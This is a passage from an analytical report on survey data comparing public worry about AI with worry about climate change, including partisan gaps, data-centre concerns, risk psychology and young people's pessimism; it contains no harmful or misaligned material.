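| Medical research | 16% | 57% |

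(Annenberg asked about mental health, the economy and medical research in February and March, and about the other six in June and July.)

Concerns about privacy, children's safety and online news all involve people using AI against others, so misuse is a large part of what Americans fear. This agrees with Quinnipiac's finding that more Americans worry about people misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. But people who cite privacy may mean different things, such as criminals cloning voices or companies legally collecting their data.

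People also raise the worry about false information without being given a list of concerns to choose from. YouGov had an AI interviewer talk with Americans about AI, then sorted their answers into topics. Information integrity and bias was the second most frequently mentioned topic, with a rather negative average sentiment of 3.5 out of 10. People who dislike AI may have been less willing to talk to an AI interviewer, so the general public could be more negative than the people interviewed.

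Jobs are the top concern about AI on some other measures. In Gallup's May survey, 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. Yet only 38% in Annenberg's survey expected AI to harm the economy, 20 points fewer than expected it to harm employment. Many people apparently think AI can help the economy while hurting workers. Their fear would then be about who gets the gains, and it could persist through years of strong growth.

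Fears about AI's effect on human relationships get less attention. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) found that about half of Americans thought AI would worsen the relationship between patients and doctors. Pasquini gives the exact figures as 47% who expected it to get worse and 10% who expected it to improve. Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old Republican in New Mexico, told the Associated Press that AI "can create a lack of personal connections" and make people lazy, but that the speed of its development didn't bother her.

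AI also seems to feel more personal than climate change. In a Pew survey from February 2026, 40% of Americans expected AI to have a negative effect on society and 31% expected one on themselves, according to Good Faith Media's *U.S. Adults Have Mixed Views of AI, Pew Study Finds* (2026). The personal figure is about three-quarters of the social one, while for climate change, the share expecting great harm to themselves was less than half the share expecting it for the United States. The comparison is rough because "a large amount of harm" is a stricter test than "negative", but the pattern fits what people say they fear about AI, since most adults have a job or personal data to lose.

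### Speed, control and trust

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast. In a September 2026 poll of 2,140 adults, 64% thought so, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). In May, YouGov (2026) had found 71% saying too fast and 2% too slowly. Pew surveyed 5,273 adults in October and found that more people than before thought AI was moving too fast (Park, 2026, *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026*).

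People can object to the speed of AI development for any of the other reasons, so it is hardly a separate fear. A worker may want time to retrain, and a parent may want schools to catch up. Rapid development does make the other harms harder to prevent, whereas the usual complaint about climate change is that governments move too slowly.

In the September poll, about eight in ten Americans said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Only about half said this of promoting innovation (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*), so respondents evidently distinguished between the goals. But the figure for human control is a poor measure of how many people fear losing control of AI, because someone who thinks this is unlikely can still want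 the government to guard against it.

"Human control" can also mean having a person check AI's decisions. Someone who wants a doctor to check a diagnosis may never have thought about machines that nobody can switch off. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that fewer than one in ten Americans would let AI decide, with nobody checking, who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or earlier medical treatment. Depending on the decision, between 45% and 54% didn't want AI involved at all. In the healthcare survey by Yam and colleagues, 60% were uncomfortable with AI being involved in tasks such as diagnosis and treatment.

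Some people have both everyday and extreme fears about AI. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern was job losses, including his own, and described self-driving trucks running day and night. He then brought up the film *The Terminator*, in which robots try to wipe out humanity, and said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". If a pollster had allowed him only one answer, the poll would have recorded only his worry about jobs.

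Distrust of government and business makes all these fears worse. In Annenberg's summer survey, 68% of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 8% thought it had done too much. Two-thirds told CBS News that government policy would certainly or probably not ensure that AI is used appropriately, and these people were especially likely to expect job losses. In Gallup's survey, 27% trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. Large majorities in the CBS poll thought AI companies wanted more power for themselves and fewer human workers.

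Chapman University found that many Americans expect AI to damage politics. Many also expect politicians to fail to manage AI. In the September poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle it well, a larger share than trusted either party. This distrust resembles the concern about climate change, where people think somebody could prevent the harm but doubt that anyone will.

### Individual users and whole countries

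Americans who frequently use AI expect less harm from it overall, but they are about as worried as other Americans about jobs and privacy. The Annenberg Public Policy Center grouped people by how often they had used AI in the past month, and heavy users were those who had used it many times or almost every day.

| Expect AI to have a negative effect on … | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
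| The United States overall | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| Education and skills | 49% | 42% | 31% |
| Children's safety online | 66% | 63% | 55% |
| Accuracy of online news | 57% | 50% | 49% |
| Employment and jobs | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Privacy and data security | 68% | 69% | 69% |

Non-users are more likely to say they aren't sure, which hides a small difference in how many expect harm to jobs. Among people who gave an opinion, 67% of non-users and 60% of heavy users expected it. The gap is far larger on the overall question, where the same calculation gives 64% and 31%. Heavy users mainly differ in expecting more benefits. For example, 72% expected AI to help medical research, compared with 31% of non-users. Using AI, or being the sort of person who uses it, seems to raise people's hopes more than it reduces their fears.

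YouGov (2026) found a similar result in March. Among Americans who had seen others use AI but had never used it themselves, 62% expected its effects on society to be mostly or entirely negative, compared with 47% of all Americans.

*AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026), a 37-country study by Gallup and Microsoft, reports that optimism about AI outweighs concern overall but that worry is high in the West. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to fear more for the future, which Gallup calls the "Paradox of the Worried West". The Netherlands, Canada, Britain, New Zealand, Ireland and Malta all rank near the top for worry.

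The two findings can both be true, as an invented example shows. Suppose 60% of people in a rich country use AI, and 50% of users and 70% of non-users are worried. In a poorer country, 20% use it, and 20% of users and 40% of non-users are worried. Users are less worried than non-users in both countries, but overall worry is higher in the rich country, where more people use AI (58%, compared with 36% in the poorer country). Something else about the rich country, such as having more office jobs for AI to replace, must be raising worry among both users and non-users.

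A gloomy mood might also cause fear of AI. Negative feelings about AI outweighed positive ones in only three of the 37 countries: the United States, Egypt and Palestine. Diego-Rosell suggested to Gault that where people are already worried or stressed, the general mood may influence how they react to AI. This outlook-first explanation fits Palestine, where people have lived through a war, better than any explanation based on the technology. But Diego-Rosell added that the data can't separate feelings about AI from feelings about everything else.

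Most of the evidence on AI comes from American polls, which probably make AI look like a bigger worry relative to climate change than it is in most other countries. The United States was one of three countries in Pew's 25-country survey where half or fewer of respondents called climate change a major threat, and it is one of the few where people feel more negative than positive about AI.

### Democrats and Republicans

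Democrats worry more than Republicans about both risks, but the gap is much wider for climate change. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) is the source of the September figures on how serious Americans think AI's risks are.

| View | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will see catastrophic effects of climate change in their lifetime (YouGov) | 73% | 20% | 53 |
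| Climate change is a very big problem for the country (Kennedy and Pula) | 63% | 14% | 49 |
| Climate change is harming Americans a great deal or quite a bit (Kennedy and Pula) | 68% | 22% | 46 |
| AI's risks are very serious (YouGov) | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| AI is developing too fast (Labow) | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| AI will harm jobs (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 66% | 50% | 16 |
| AI will harm privacy (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 74% | 65% | 9 |
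| AI will have a negative effect on the US (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 41% | 36% | 5 |

Every partisan gap on climate change is about twice as large as the largest partisan gap on AI. Half or more of Republicans expect AI to harm jobs and privacy, so AI could in principle make people in both parties gloomier. Climate change is unlikely to have that effect on Republicans, because few of them expect much harm from it.

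However, the gap between Democrats and Republicans on whether AI is developing too fast was 22 points in AP-NORC's September poll but only nine in YouGov's May poll. Democrats answered almost the same way in both, while the share of Republicans who said it was too fast was 68% in May and 54% in September. Republicans may have changed their minds over the summer as President Trump argued against slowing down, or the two samples may differ.

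Republican views of climate change can also shift quickly. YouGov found that 48% of Republicans thought climate change was likely to seriously damage the global economy in May 2025, but only 29% did in December. The earlier poll offered a different set of outcomes, which may account for part of the drop.

According to Kennedy and Pula, Democrats with more education are more likely to say that human activity causes most of global warming, but education makes no difference among Republicans. Doubts about the government's handling of AI are more evenly spread. In the CBS News poll, majorities at every level of education shared them.

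### How many people hold both worries

Even when pollsters ask about the two worries in separate surveys, the results can be used to calculate the minimum and maximum share of people who hold both. About 46% of Americans say climate change is harming people in the country a great deal or quite a bit, and 64% say AI is developing too fast. Those shares add up to 110%, so at least 10% of Americans must hold both views, and at most 46% can.

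Among Democrats the limits are tighter. With 68% seeing substantial climate harm and 76% saying AI is moving too fast, at least 44% must think both. Among Republicans no more than 22% can, because only that many see substantial climate harm. So about six in ten or more of the Republicans who think AI is moving too fast don't think climate change is doing much harm to Americans. For them at least, worry about AI isn't part of a general worry about the planet. (The two surveys used different samples, so these limits could be a few points off.)

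Party affiliation alone would add little to the overlap between the two worries. Suppose the country were half Democrats and half Republicans, and the two views were unrelated within each party. Then 32% of people would hold both, compared with 29% if the views were unrelated in the country as a whole. If the true share is well above 32%, something besides party must connect the worries, such as a gloomy temperament or distrust of large companies. YouGov's 2023 poll suggests temperament plays some part, since people concerned about one cause of extinction tended to be concerned about others.

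### AI's electricity and water

The two worries overlap because AI runs in data centres, which use a lot of electricity and often water for cooling. In AP-NORC's July poll, 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact, up from 41% in 2025. Labow reports that 47% expected AI to do the environment more harm than good, up from 33%. Young adults drove a similarly sharp rise in environmental concerns about AI in Pew's October survey.

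People are more concerned about AI's environmental impact than about that of older industries. *Public attitudes toward climate policy, technology, and the environment* (AP-NORC, 2025) reports that 41% were highly concerned about AI in 2025, compared with 29% for cryptocurrency, 29% for meat production and 23% for air travel. A year later, the figures for meat and air travel were still only about three in ten, according to *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental impact of AI* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026). If growing concern for the environment had caused the rise in concern about AI, concern about meat should have risen too, but it hardly changed. The rise seems to come mostly from how people see AI.

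Someone who fears that AI will speed up global warming has one worry, but pollsters may count it as concern about AI, climate change, or both, depending on what they ask. This overlap is a reason not to assume, as the finite pool of worry hypothesis does, that the two concerns always compete. New alarm about data centres could raise concern about both.

Not all of this concern is about the climate, though. About four in ten Republicans are highly concerned about AI's environmental impact, nearly twice the share who say climate change is doing substantial harm to Americans. Many of them must be worried about something else, most likely electricity bills and water, since most Americans are highly concerned about data centres' effect on local power prices or the water supply. Fengqi You, an energy systems engineer at Cornell University, told Ramakrishnan and Sanders that data centres' water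 use is "nationally modest but potentially locally decisive". Their share of national electricity use is larger, and the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimates that it could reach 11.8% by 2030.

Opposition to data centres can also grow while people's general view of AI stays the same. The share of Americans who opposed new ones in their area rose from 49% to 61% between Annenberg's two surveys, four months apart. Over the same period, the share expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country went from 42% to 39%, well within the margin of error. Most of the respondents were the same people both times, so a different sample can't explain the rise. *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) reports that views of data centres had also worsened in Pew's surveys since January, although many people still knew little about them. A vote against a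 local data centre is therefore weak evidence that the voter fears AI.

### Dread and unfamiliarity

In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic gave the best-known explanation of why some risks frighten people more than others. He and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards, from bicycles to nuclear power, on qualities such as how new they were and how well people could control them. Two dimensions, dread and unfamiliarity, accounted for most of the variation in the ratings. A hazard scores high on dread if it seems uncontrollable, catastrophic, deadly and unfair in who bears the risk. It scores high on unfamiliarity if it seems new, hard to observe, poorly understood by science and slow to show its effects.

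Dread mattered most to how people judged risk. The more dread a hazard inspired, the riskier they thought it was and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. Experts' judgements followed the expected number of deaths much more closely than the public's did. Two of the groups Slovic studied, college students and members of the League of Women Voters, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it 20th.

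Both climate change and AI have several of the qualities that inspire dread. People who worry about either see little they can do about it personally, and many think it could be catastrophic. They also want the government to do more, as Slovic's account predicts. Sixty percent say it does too little about climate change, and 68% say it has done too little to regulate AI. But the harms most people expect from AI, such as losing a job or their privacy, are seldom fatal, so they are not the most dreadful ones. Annenberg's list of harms didn't include extinction or loss of control, so it can't show whether people would have rated those higher.

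More Americans are highly concerned about the environmental impact of AI than about that of meat, even though livestock produces far more greenhouse gas than data centres. Unfamiliarity helps to explain this difference, since people have eaten meat all their lives, while a data centre the size of several warehouses is new to most towns.

Slovic's account explains changes over time less well. If AI frightened people mainly because it was unfamiliar, fear should fade as they get used to it. The share of Americans who told Gallup that AI does more harm than good did fall from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025. But it was back at 39% in 2026, even though 70% of people now called themselves at least somewhat knowledgeable about AI, up from 64% in 2024. A Quinnipiac University poll likewise found in March that AI use was rising while opinions of it were getting worse. Slovic's account could still hold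 for AI, since people may know a chatbot well and have no idea what AI will do to their children's careers. Climate change is harder for it to explain, because the subject has been in the news for decades and Democrats have become more pessimistic about it.

Slovic and his colleagues later argued that people judge a technology partly by whether they like it, so those who see large benefits tend to see small risks. This only partly describes the heavy AI users in Annenberg's survey, who expect more benefits than non-users do but nearly as much harm to jobs and privacy.

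The party gap is the largest problem for an explanation based on the hazards themselves. Democrats and Republicans face the same warming, but 68% of Democrats say it is doing substantial harm, compared with 22% of Republicans. Slovic's own research suggests a reason. In 1994 he, James Flynn and C. K. Mertz found that white men rated a wide range of environmental and health risks lower than women and non-white men did. Most of the difference came from about 30% of the white men, who rated the risks very low. These men tended to be richer, better educated and more conservative than other people. They also trusted authorities more and saw society as less unfair.

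Women's greater worry in that study therefore had little to do with the hazards being more dangerous to them. Worry seems to depend on whether people trust those who manage a risk and expect to share in the benefits. For climate change, at least, trust also fits the recent changes better than dread or unfamiliarity does. Democrats lost confidence in governments while their beliefs about the cause of warming stayed the same. The evidence for AI is more mixed. Trust in businesses' use of AI fell most among Republicans in the past year, from 41% to 35%, but they remain the most trusting group and the least worried about its risks.

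## What young people fear about the future

Commentators blame climate change for young people's gloom more often than for anyone else's. They usually cite a 2021 survey in which the psychotherapist Caroline Hickman and colleagues questioned 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries. Of these, 59% were very or extremely worried about climate change, three-quarters agreed that the future is frightening, and more than half agreed that humanity is doomed. The survey also found that 55% thought they wouldn't have the same opportunities as their parents and 39% were hesitant to have children (L'Engle, Sahoo and colleagues, *Hope and Fear*, 2026).

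Climate change clearly frightens many young people. But when pollsters let them name or rate other worries as well, money usually comes first.

### What the 2021 survey asked

Hickman and colleagues introduced the statements about the future with the question "Does climate change make you think of any of the following?", so they did not ask people what makes the future frightening. Someone who worries mostly about rent could still agree that the future is frightening, because climate change frightens them too. Just as many people might have agreed if the question had been about housing costs or AI.

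At least 16% of the sample agreed that the future is frightening without being very or extremely worried about climate change, since 75% agreed and 59% were that worried.

Researchers who cite the survey sometimes leave out the question respondents were asked. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* (Ogunbode, Player and colleagues, 2025) states that 75% "reported feeling frightened by the future", which makes the figure look like a measure of general pessimism.

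The Harvard Youth Poll, a twice-yearly survey of Americans aged 18 to 29, asks about their prospects without mentioning the climate. In the autumn of 2021, 39% expected to be better off financially than their parents, more than twice the 17% who expected to be worse off, according to *Young Americans are losing faith in the future — and Trump* (Peck and Talev, 2026). The 17% isn't directly comparable with the 55% in Hickman's ten-country survey, which included the United States, because Harvard asked only about money and let people answer "about the same".

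Young Americans were less gloomy about the country in 2021 than at any other time since 2009. In March of that year, 35% thought the United States was on the wrong track, compared with 62% in the autumn of 2026. Gallup's measure of climate worry among all adults was about the same in both years, so something other than climate worry probably caused most of the change.

### Doom and daily life

In 2022 L'Engle and colleagues put similar statements to 521 students at a university in northern California. 61% said climate change made them think that humanity is doomed, and 56% said they were hesitant to have children. Yet 86% thought that collective action would help combat climate change or environmental damage. At least 47% must therefore have agreed both that humanity is doomed and that collective action would help, so many of them probably meant "doomed" as an expression of alarm rather than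 a forecast.

Only 17% of invited students completed the survey, and 78% of respondents were women. Students who cared about the climate were probably more likely to take part, so the results may exaggerate how alarmed students at that university were.

Estimates of how much climate change disturbs young people's daily lives vary even more. In Hickman's survey, 45% said their feelings about climate change negatively affected their daily lives, as did 38% in a 2023 survey of 15,793 Americans aged 16 to 25. L'Engle and colleagues asked students how often in the past two weeks thoughts about the environment had affected their sleep, their studies or work, and their time with family and friends. About 58% reported some effect, but fewer than 10% reported an effect on at least half of the days. A journalist could report either figure as the share of students whose daily lives suffer because of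 climate change.

Rodney-Wolf, Eisenschmidt and Schmitz (2026), in *Scoping review*, found that the share of people under 25 who had climate anxiety, worry, concern or distress ranged from 18% to 90% across 51 studies. They attribute this range to inconsistent definitions and measures. Whether most young people have climate anxiety therefore depends on whether the term includes ordinary worry.

### Climate anxiety beside other stressors

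Ogunbode and colleagues tested how much climate anxiety matters to young people in Britain after accounting for other worries. They surveyed 461 students at three English universities between November 2021 and January 2022, and 400 people aged 18 to 25 from an online panel in March 2022. Everyone answered questions about climate anxiety, money, health, loneliness and Covid-19, and about symptoms of depression, anxiety and insomnia. The panel also answered a question about the war in Ukraine.

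The researchers measured climate anxiety with statements such as "Thinking about climate change makes it difficult for me to sleep". Only 6.5% of the students and 7.8% of the panel had moderate or severe climate anxiety by this measure.

Considered alone, climate anxiety was associated with worse mental health and worse sleep. But people with more climate anxiety also tended to be lonelier and more worried about money and health. To separate these factors, the study added each one to every possible combination of the others (along with age and gender) and calculated how much it improved the prediction of mental health and sleep on average. The table shows these improvements as a percentage of the variation between people.

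| Worry | Mental health, students | Mental health, panel | Insomnia, students | Insomnia, panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 21.4% | 23.1% | 6.9% | 9.7% |
| Health | 12.9% | 13.5% | 7.0% | 5.6% |
| Money | 8.0% | 15.3% | 13.5% | 11.2% |
| Covid-19 | 2.6% | 2.2% | 0.6% | 4.3% |
| Climate change | 0.8% | 1.4% | 4.2% | 0.9% |
| War in Ukraine | – | 0.8% | – | 0.3% |

Loneliness was the best predictor of poor mental health in both samples, and worry about money was the best predictor of insomnia. In the panel, climate anxiety alone would account for about 7% of the variation in mental health, but its average contribution was only 1.4% because most of what it seemed to explain overlapped with the other worries. After accounting for those worries, climate anxiety's only statistically detectable link was with insomnia among students.

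This method may underestimate climate anxiety. If fear of climate change makes some people feel lonely because nobody around them shares it, the method attributes part of that effect to loneliness. Ogunbode and colleagues also warn that their findings may not apply to people with severe climate anxiety, because their samples included very few. However, they got similar results with a different measure, based on negative emotions rather than trouble sleeping or enjoying life.

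People can worry a lot about a world event without it affecting their mental health much. A few weeks after the invasion of Ukraine, the panel rated their worry about the war at 4.1 out of 5 on average, but that worry accounted for less than 1% of the variation in either mental health or insomnia. Climate change may be similar, since many people consider it serious but distant.

The study is weaker evidence about pessimism, because a person can sleep well and still expect the world to get worse. It also provides no evidence about AI, since its data predate ChatGPT's release.

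In more recent British evidence, climate change also ranks below everyday problems. Ogunbode and colleagues cite a 2025 poll of 2,307 people aged 16 to 29 about what made them feel nervous, anxious or on edge. Money, pressure at work, and job security or unemployment were the top three answers, and climate change and the environment came last of 13. In an earlier British study, the researchers calculated that climate worry outweighed other worries for only about 14% of young people.

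### Young Americans in the Harvard Youth Poll

The Harvard Youth Poll of autumn 2026 surveyed 2,024 Americans between 30 September and 7 October. The Harvard Crimson's *Democratic Youth Vote Dominates Midterm Predictions, Harvard Poll Finds* (2026) reports that 69% felt more fearful than hopeful about the country's future. Only 9% thought the country was heading in the right direction, matching the low of spring 2024.

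In the poll, 27% of young Americans expected to be worse off financially than their parents, and 25% expected to be better off. The first group had never been larger than the second before, but the difference is within the margin of error. The long-term decline is much clearer. In 2003, when Harvard asked only college students, 74% expected to be better off than their parents, compared with 28% of students in 2026. Most of that decline probably happened before ChatGPT, since only 39% of all young adults expected to be better off in 2021, and students are only slightly more hopeful than others their age.

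Living costs and corruption were the leading priorities. Among registered voters with at least an even chance of voting, 91% called the cost of living important to their vote and 88% called government corruption important. Rising prices were a serious threat to long-term financial security for 79% of young people, compared with 68% for the power of large corporations, 68% for trade wars and 64% for AI replacing jobs. AI is therefore close behind some of their main economic fears, but the question covered only financial security, so it didn't measure other reasons to fear AI.

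Press reports of the autumn poll give no figure for climate change, but the spring poll included several. In the Harvard Institute of Politics' *Survey of Young Americans' Attitudes toward Politics and Public Service* (2026), people rated eight issues, none of which was AI.

| Issue | An urgent crisis | Puts me at a lot of personal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Rising prices and inflation | 46% | 50% |
| Cost of housing | 40% | 41% |
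| Access to affordable health care | 38% | 29% |
| US military action against Iran | 36% | 16% |
| Long-term changes in the climate | 35% | 26% |
| Fentanyl deaths and overdoses | 31% | 8% |
| Crime and disorder | 25% | 16% |
| Illegal immigration at the Mexican border | 20% | 10% |

Climate change ranked fifth among the issues people called an urgent crisis and fourth among those they called a large personal risk. About as many people called the war with Iran a crisis, but fewer saw it as a large personal risk. Prices and housing were the only issues that at least as many people called a large personal risk as called a crisis. This is one reason to think they affect young people's expectations for their own lives most.

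In its spring poll, Harvard asked young people an open question about which national issue concerned them most. 2% named the environment or global warming, the same share as in autumn 2025, while 28% named an economic issue and 17% named war. Neither poll had a category for AI, although some people may have named it in answers grouped as "other", which made up 11% in the spring.

Climate change got much higher percentages in surveys of young Americans that used other question formats. When a survey for UNICEF USA (2025) gave people aged 14 to 22 a list of issues, 41% chose climate change as one of the most important facing the country. It came eighth, while the cost of living and housing came first with 59%, and AI was not in the top ten. When the advocacy group URGE (2026) asked young people to rate their concern about "climate change and pollution", 93% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans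 had at least some. Those percentages are probably especially high because respondents could have been thinking of dirty air or water.

In *Disillusion runs deep among young Americans* (Boles, 2026), John Della Volpe, who directs the Harvard poll, attributes young people's low confidence in the country's direction to economic concern and a feeling that politics ignores them. The poll's results fit this explanation, though they don't prove it. Politics certainly matters, since only 4% of young Democrats thought the country was heading in the right direction in the autumn of 2025, compared with 33% of young Republicans. Fear of AI can't explain that gap, because nearly as many Republicans (59%) as Democrats (66%) saw AI as a threat to their job prospects in the *Harvard Youth Poll* (Harvard Institute of Politics, 2025).

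Young people are also gloomier about the country than about their own surroundings. YouGov surveyed 3,310 young voters in contested states for Alliance for Youth Power's *September 2026 youth survey* (2026). About 80% thought the country was on the wrong track, but only 49% said the same of their own community. For many, though, the economic worry is personal, since 43% said their finances had got worse over the past year and only 16% said they had improved.

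### Young Europeans

Young Europeans have also become less hopeful about their own lives. TUI Stiftung, the foundation of the travel company TUI, surveyed 8,024 people aged 16 to 26 in Germany, Britain, France, Spain, Italy, Greece and Poland for *Young Europe 2026* (2026). The share who were optimistic about their own future fell from 70% in 2017 to 57% in the spring of 2026, according to Social Justice Ireland's *Young Europe 2026* (2026). Optimism fell in all seven countries, including from 66% to 52% in Germany.

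Social Justice Ireland, a campaign group, attributes much of this pessimism to economic insecurity. In 2026, 47% of young Europeans called their country's economy poor, and 28% described their own finances negatively. These figures fit this explanation, but don't show that the people with money problems were the ones who lost hope.

Climate change is a more plausible cause of pessimism among young people in Europe than in the United States. The same foundation's survey in April 2022 found that young Europeans still saw it as the biggest threat, even though Russia had invaded Ukraine two months earlier (DW, *How are young Europeans coping in times of crisis?*). In Eurobarometer's *EU challenges and priorities*, 28% of young people named climate change and environmental issues as a challenge for the European Union, while the cost of living and conflicts around the world tied for first at 32%.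 But people may be more likely to name climate change when asked about the EU than about their own country, as they are when asked about the world.

### Growing concern about AI

In June 2026, 55% of American adults under 30 said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, the first time a majority had said so. Pew Research Center found that concern had risen differently in each age group.

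| More concerned than excited about AI | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–29 | 31% | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| Aged 30–49 | 34% | 34% | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% |
| Aged 50–64 | 41% | 43% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
| Aged 65 and over | 43% | 45% | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |

Concern about AI has stayed level among all adults since 2023, but it has risen 13 points among people under 30 and fallen 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. It therefore fits the timing of pessimism among young people better than among the whole population. The share of young Americans in the Harvard poll who expected to be better off than their parents fell from 30% to 25% between autumn 2025 and autumn 2026, as their concern about AI was growing. However, the war with Iran began in the same period, and young people were also worried about prices.

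Jobs are a large part of the concern. In 2026, 73% of people under 30 expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 61% in 2024. The rise was larger than in any other age group, and young people are now about as likely to expect job losses as people aged 30 to 64.

Some young people believe that these losses have already begun. In a poll of 1,075 Americans aged 18 to 34, reported in August in *Youth poll* (Talev, 2026), 27% said that they or someone they knew had lost a job because an employer replaced them with AI. This included 3% who said they had lost one themselves and 24% who knew someone who had. A 3% rate of job loss could explain the 24%, because if everyone knew ten other workers, about 26% would know at least one person who had lost a job to AI. Talev notes that research suggests the true share of job losses from AI is smaller than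 people believe.

Cyrus Beschloss, whose firm Generation Lab ran the poll, said young people were unhappy with the president, the economy and both parties, and said of AI that "it's easy to point to one faceless thing as the cause". His view fits the outlook-first account and would help explain why many blame AI for lost jobs, but the poll didn't test it.

In the same poll, 71% said they were at least as comfortable with AI as they had been a year earlier. This could still be consistent with Pew's results, because the 71% would include anyone who was uneasy a year ago and is equally uneasy now. People can also enjoy using a chatbot while fearing that an employer will replace them with one.

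### Has AI overtaken climate change?

No recent survey seems to have asked young people about AI and climate change in the same words. The nearest comparison is between two Harvard polls taken a few months apart. In November 2025, 26% of young Americans called AI a major threat to their job prospects (Harvard Institute of Politics, *Survey of Young Americans' Attitudes toward Politics and Public Service*, 2025). The following spring, 26% said that climate change put them at a lot of personal risk. AI was thus a personal worry alongside climate change, but both were far behind rising prices, at 50%.

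AI may have moved ahead since then, because young people's concern about it was still growing in 2026. In Harvard's autumn poll, 64% called AI replacing jobs a serious threat to their financial security. This seems to confirm the trend, but Harvard had asked a different question a year earlier, so the two results are not directly comparable. Outside the United States, there is less reason to think AI has overtaken climate change, since every generation in AXA's 19-country survey still ranked climate change first in 2026.

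A 2026 poll by the advocacy group Research!America offers a more direct comparison, although it didn't cover only young people. The group asked why today's children in America will grow up worse off, and people could select any number of reasons. Inflation came first (54%), followed by too much time on social media (50%) and fewer jobs (47%). The effects of climate change (36%) and the emergence of new technologies such as AI (34%) were almost level. Some of the people who selected fewer jobs may also have been thinking of AI.

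Young Americans' worries about AI are mostly about work. In the autumn of 2025, 44% expected it to take opportunities away from them, 14% expected it to create more, and 41% expected it to make work less meaningful. Pew has found that adults under 30 are the age group most likely to think AI will be bad for society and for them personally, and that they largely expect it to make human connection and creativity harder to find.

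AI is also only a small part of young Americans' worries about money. When Harvard asked in November 2025 which economic issue the government should address first, 37% chose inflation and 10% chose jobs. In the open question the following spring, only 1% named jobs or unemployment as the national issue that concerned them most. If fear of losing work to AI were the main reason young people were gloomy about the economy, far more of them would probably have mentioned jobs.

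## Does worry about climate change or AI cause a gloomy outlook?

People who expect the world to end soon tend to see global risks as more severe than other people do, and people who worry about one public problem tend to worry about others. Both findings fit the outlook-first account, in which general gloom makes particular risks look worse, but they would also appear if fear of particular risks made people gloomy. Two political scientists in Zurich have run experiments on how alarming headlines about AI affect what people think of AI, but they did not measure how pessimistic people were.

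### Belief in the end of the world

For *End of world beliefs are common* (2026), Billet, White and colleagues surveyed more than 3,400 people in the United States and Canada. They developed a questionnaire about the end of the world in six pilot studies with a total of 2,079 people. They then gave it to 1,409 American adults, who included Catholics, mainline and evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion. Nearly a third of these Americans said the world would end within their lifetime.

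Only 9% of Britons told YouGov in January 2022 that human extinction was likely in their lifetime. Britain is less religious, but the wording probably matters too. In DW's *American apocalypse* (2026), Billet explains that some people take "the end of the world" to mean extinction, others the collapse or transformation of civilisation, and others the destruction of the planet. The team also chose participants for religious variety, so the one-third figure is only a rough guide to the country as a whole.

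The questionnaire covers five separate beliefs. The results in the table come from Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, and from two university press releases, UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* and UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?*

| Belief | What it measures | How people with high scores responded to global risks |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness | How soon the end will come | Saw the risk as more severe and gave more support to extreme action |
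| Human cause | Whether human actions will bring it about | Saw the risk as more severe and gave more support to extreme action |
| Divine cause | Whether God or another supernatural force will bring it about | Gave less support to extreme action |
| Personal control | How much influence people feel they have over it | Were more willing to accept drastic measures |
| Feeling about the end | Whether it will be good or bad | Those who thought it would be good tolerated more risk, but also gave more support to extreme action |

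After filling in the questionnaire, each person read about one of five kinds of global risk, chosen at random: economic (such as a debt crisis), environmental (natural disasters), geopolitical (nuclear war), societal (a pandemic) or technological (AI and disinformation). They then rated how severe the risk was and how much of the harm they would tolerate. They also said whether they would support extreme action against it, such as martial law or spending 10% of national income on the problem.

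People were randomly assigned a kind of risk to rate, so those who expected the end soon couldn't choose the one that frightened them most, and were as likely to rate a debt crisis as a nuclear war. They still tended to give higher ratings than other people did, as the outlook-first account predicts. Petrova reports this result for global threats in general, so the link may be stronger for some of the five than for others. Because each person rated only one kind of risk, the study can't show that the same people would rate all five highly. YouGov's 2023 poll on nine causes of extinction is better evidence of that.

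The researchers could randomly assign the risks but not people's beliefs. Expecting the end soon may make people take AI more seriously, or people who already fear AI may come to expect the end soon. Alarming news could also cause both. The links remained after Billet and colleagues accounted for neuroticism, conservatism, conspiratorial thinking and religious fundamentalism. This makes it less likely that one of these traits explains the results, but it doesn't help show whether the belief or the fear came first.

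The links are also fairly modest. According to StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026), beliefs about the end of the world accounted for about 15% of the variation in how severe people thought the risks were.

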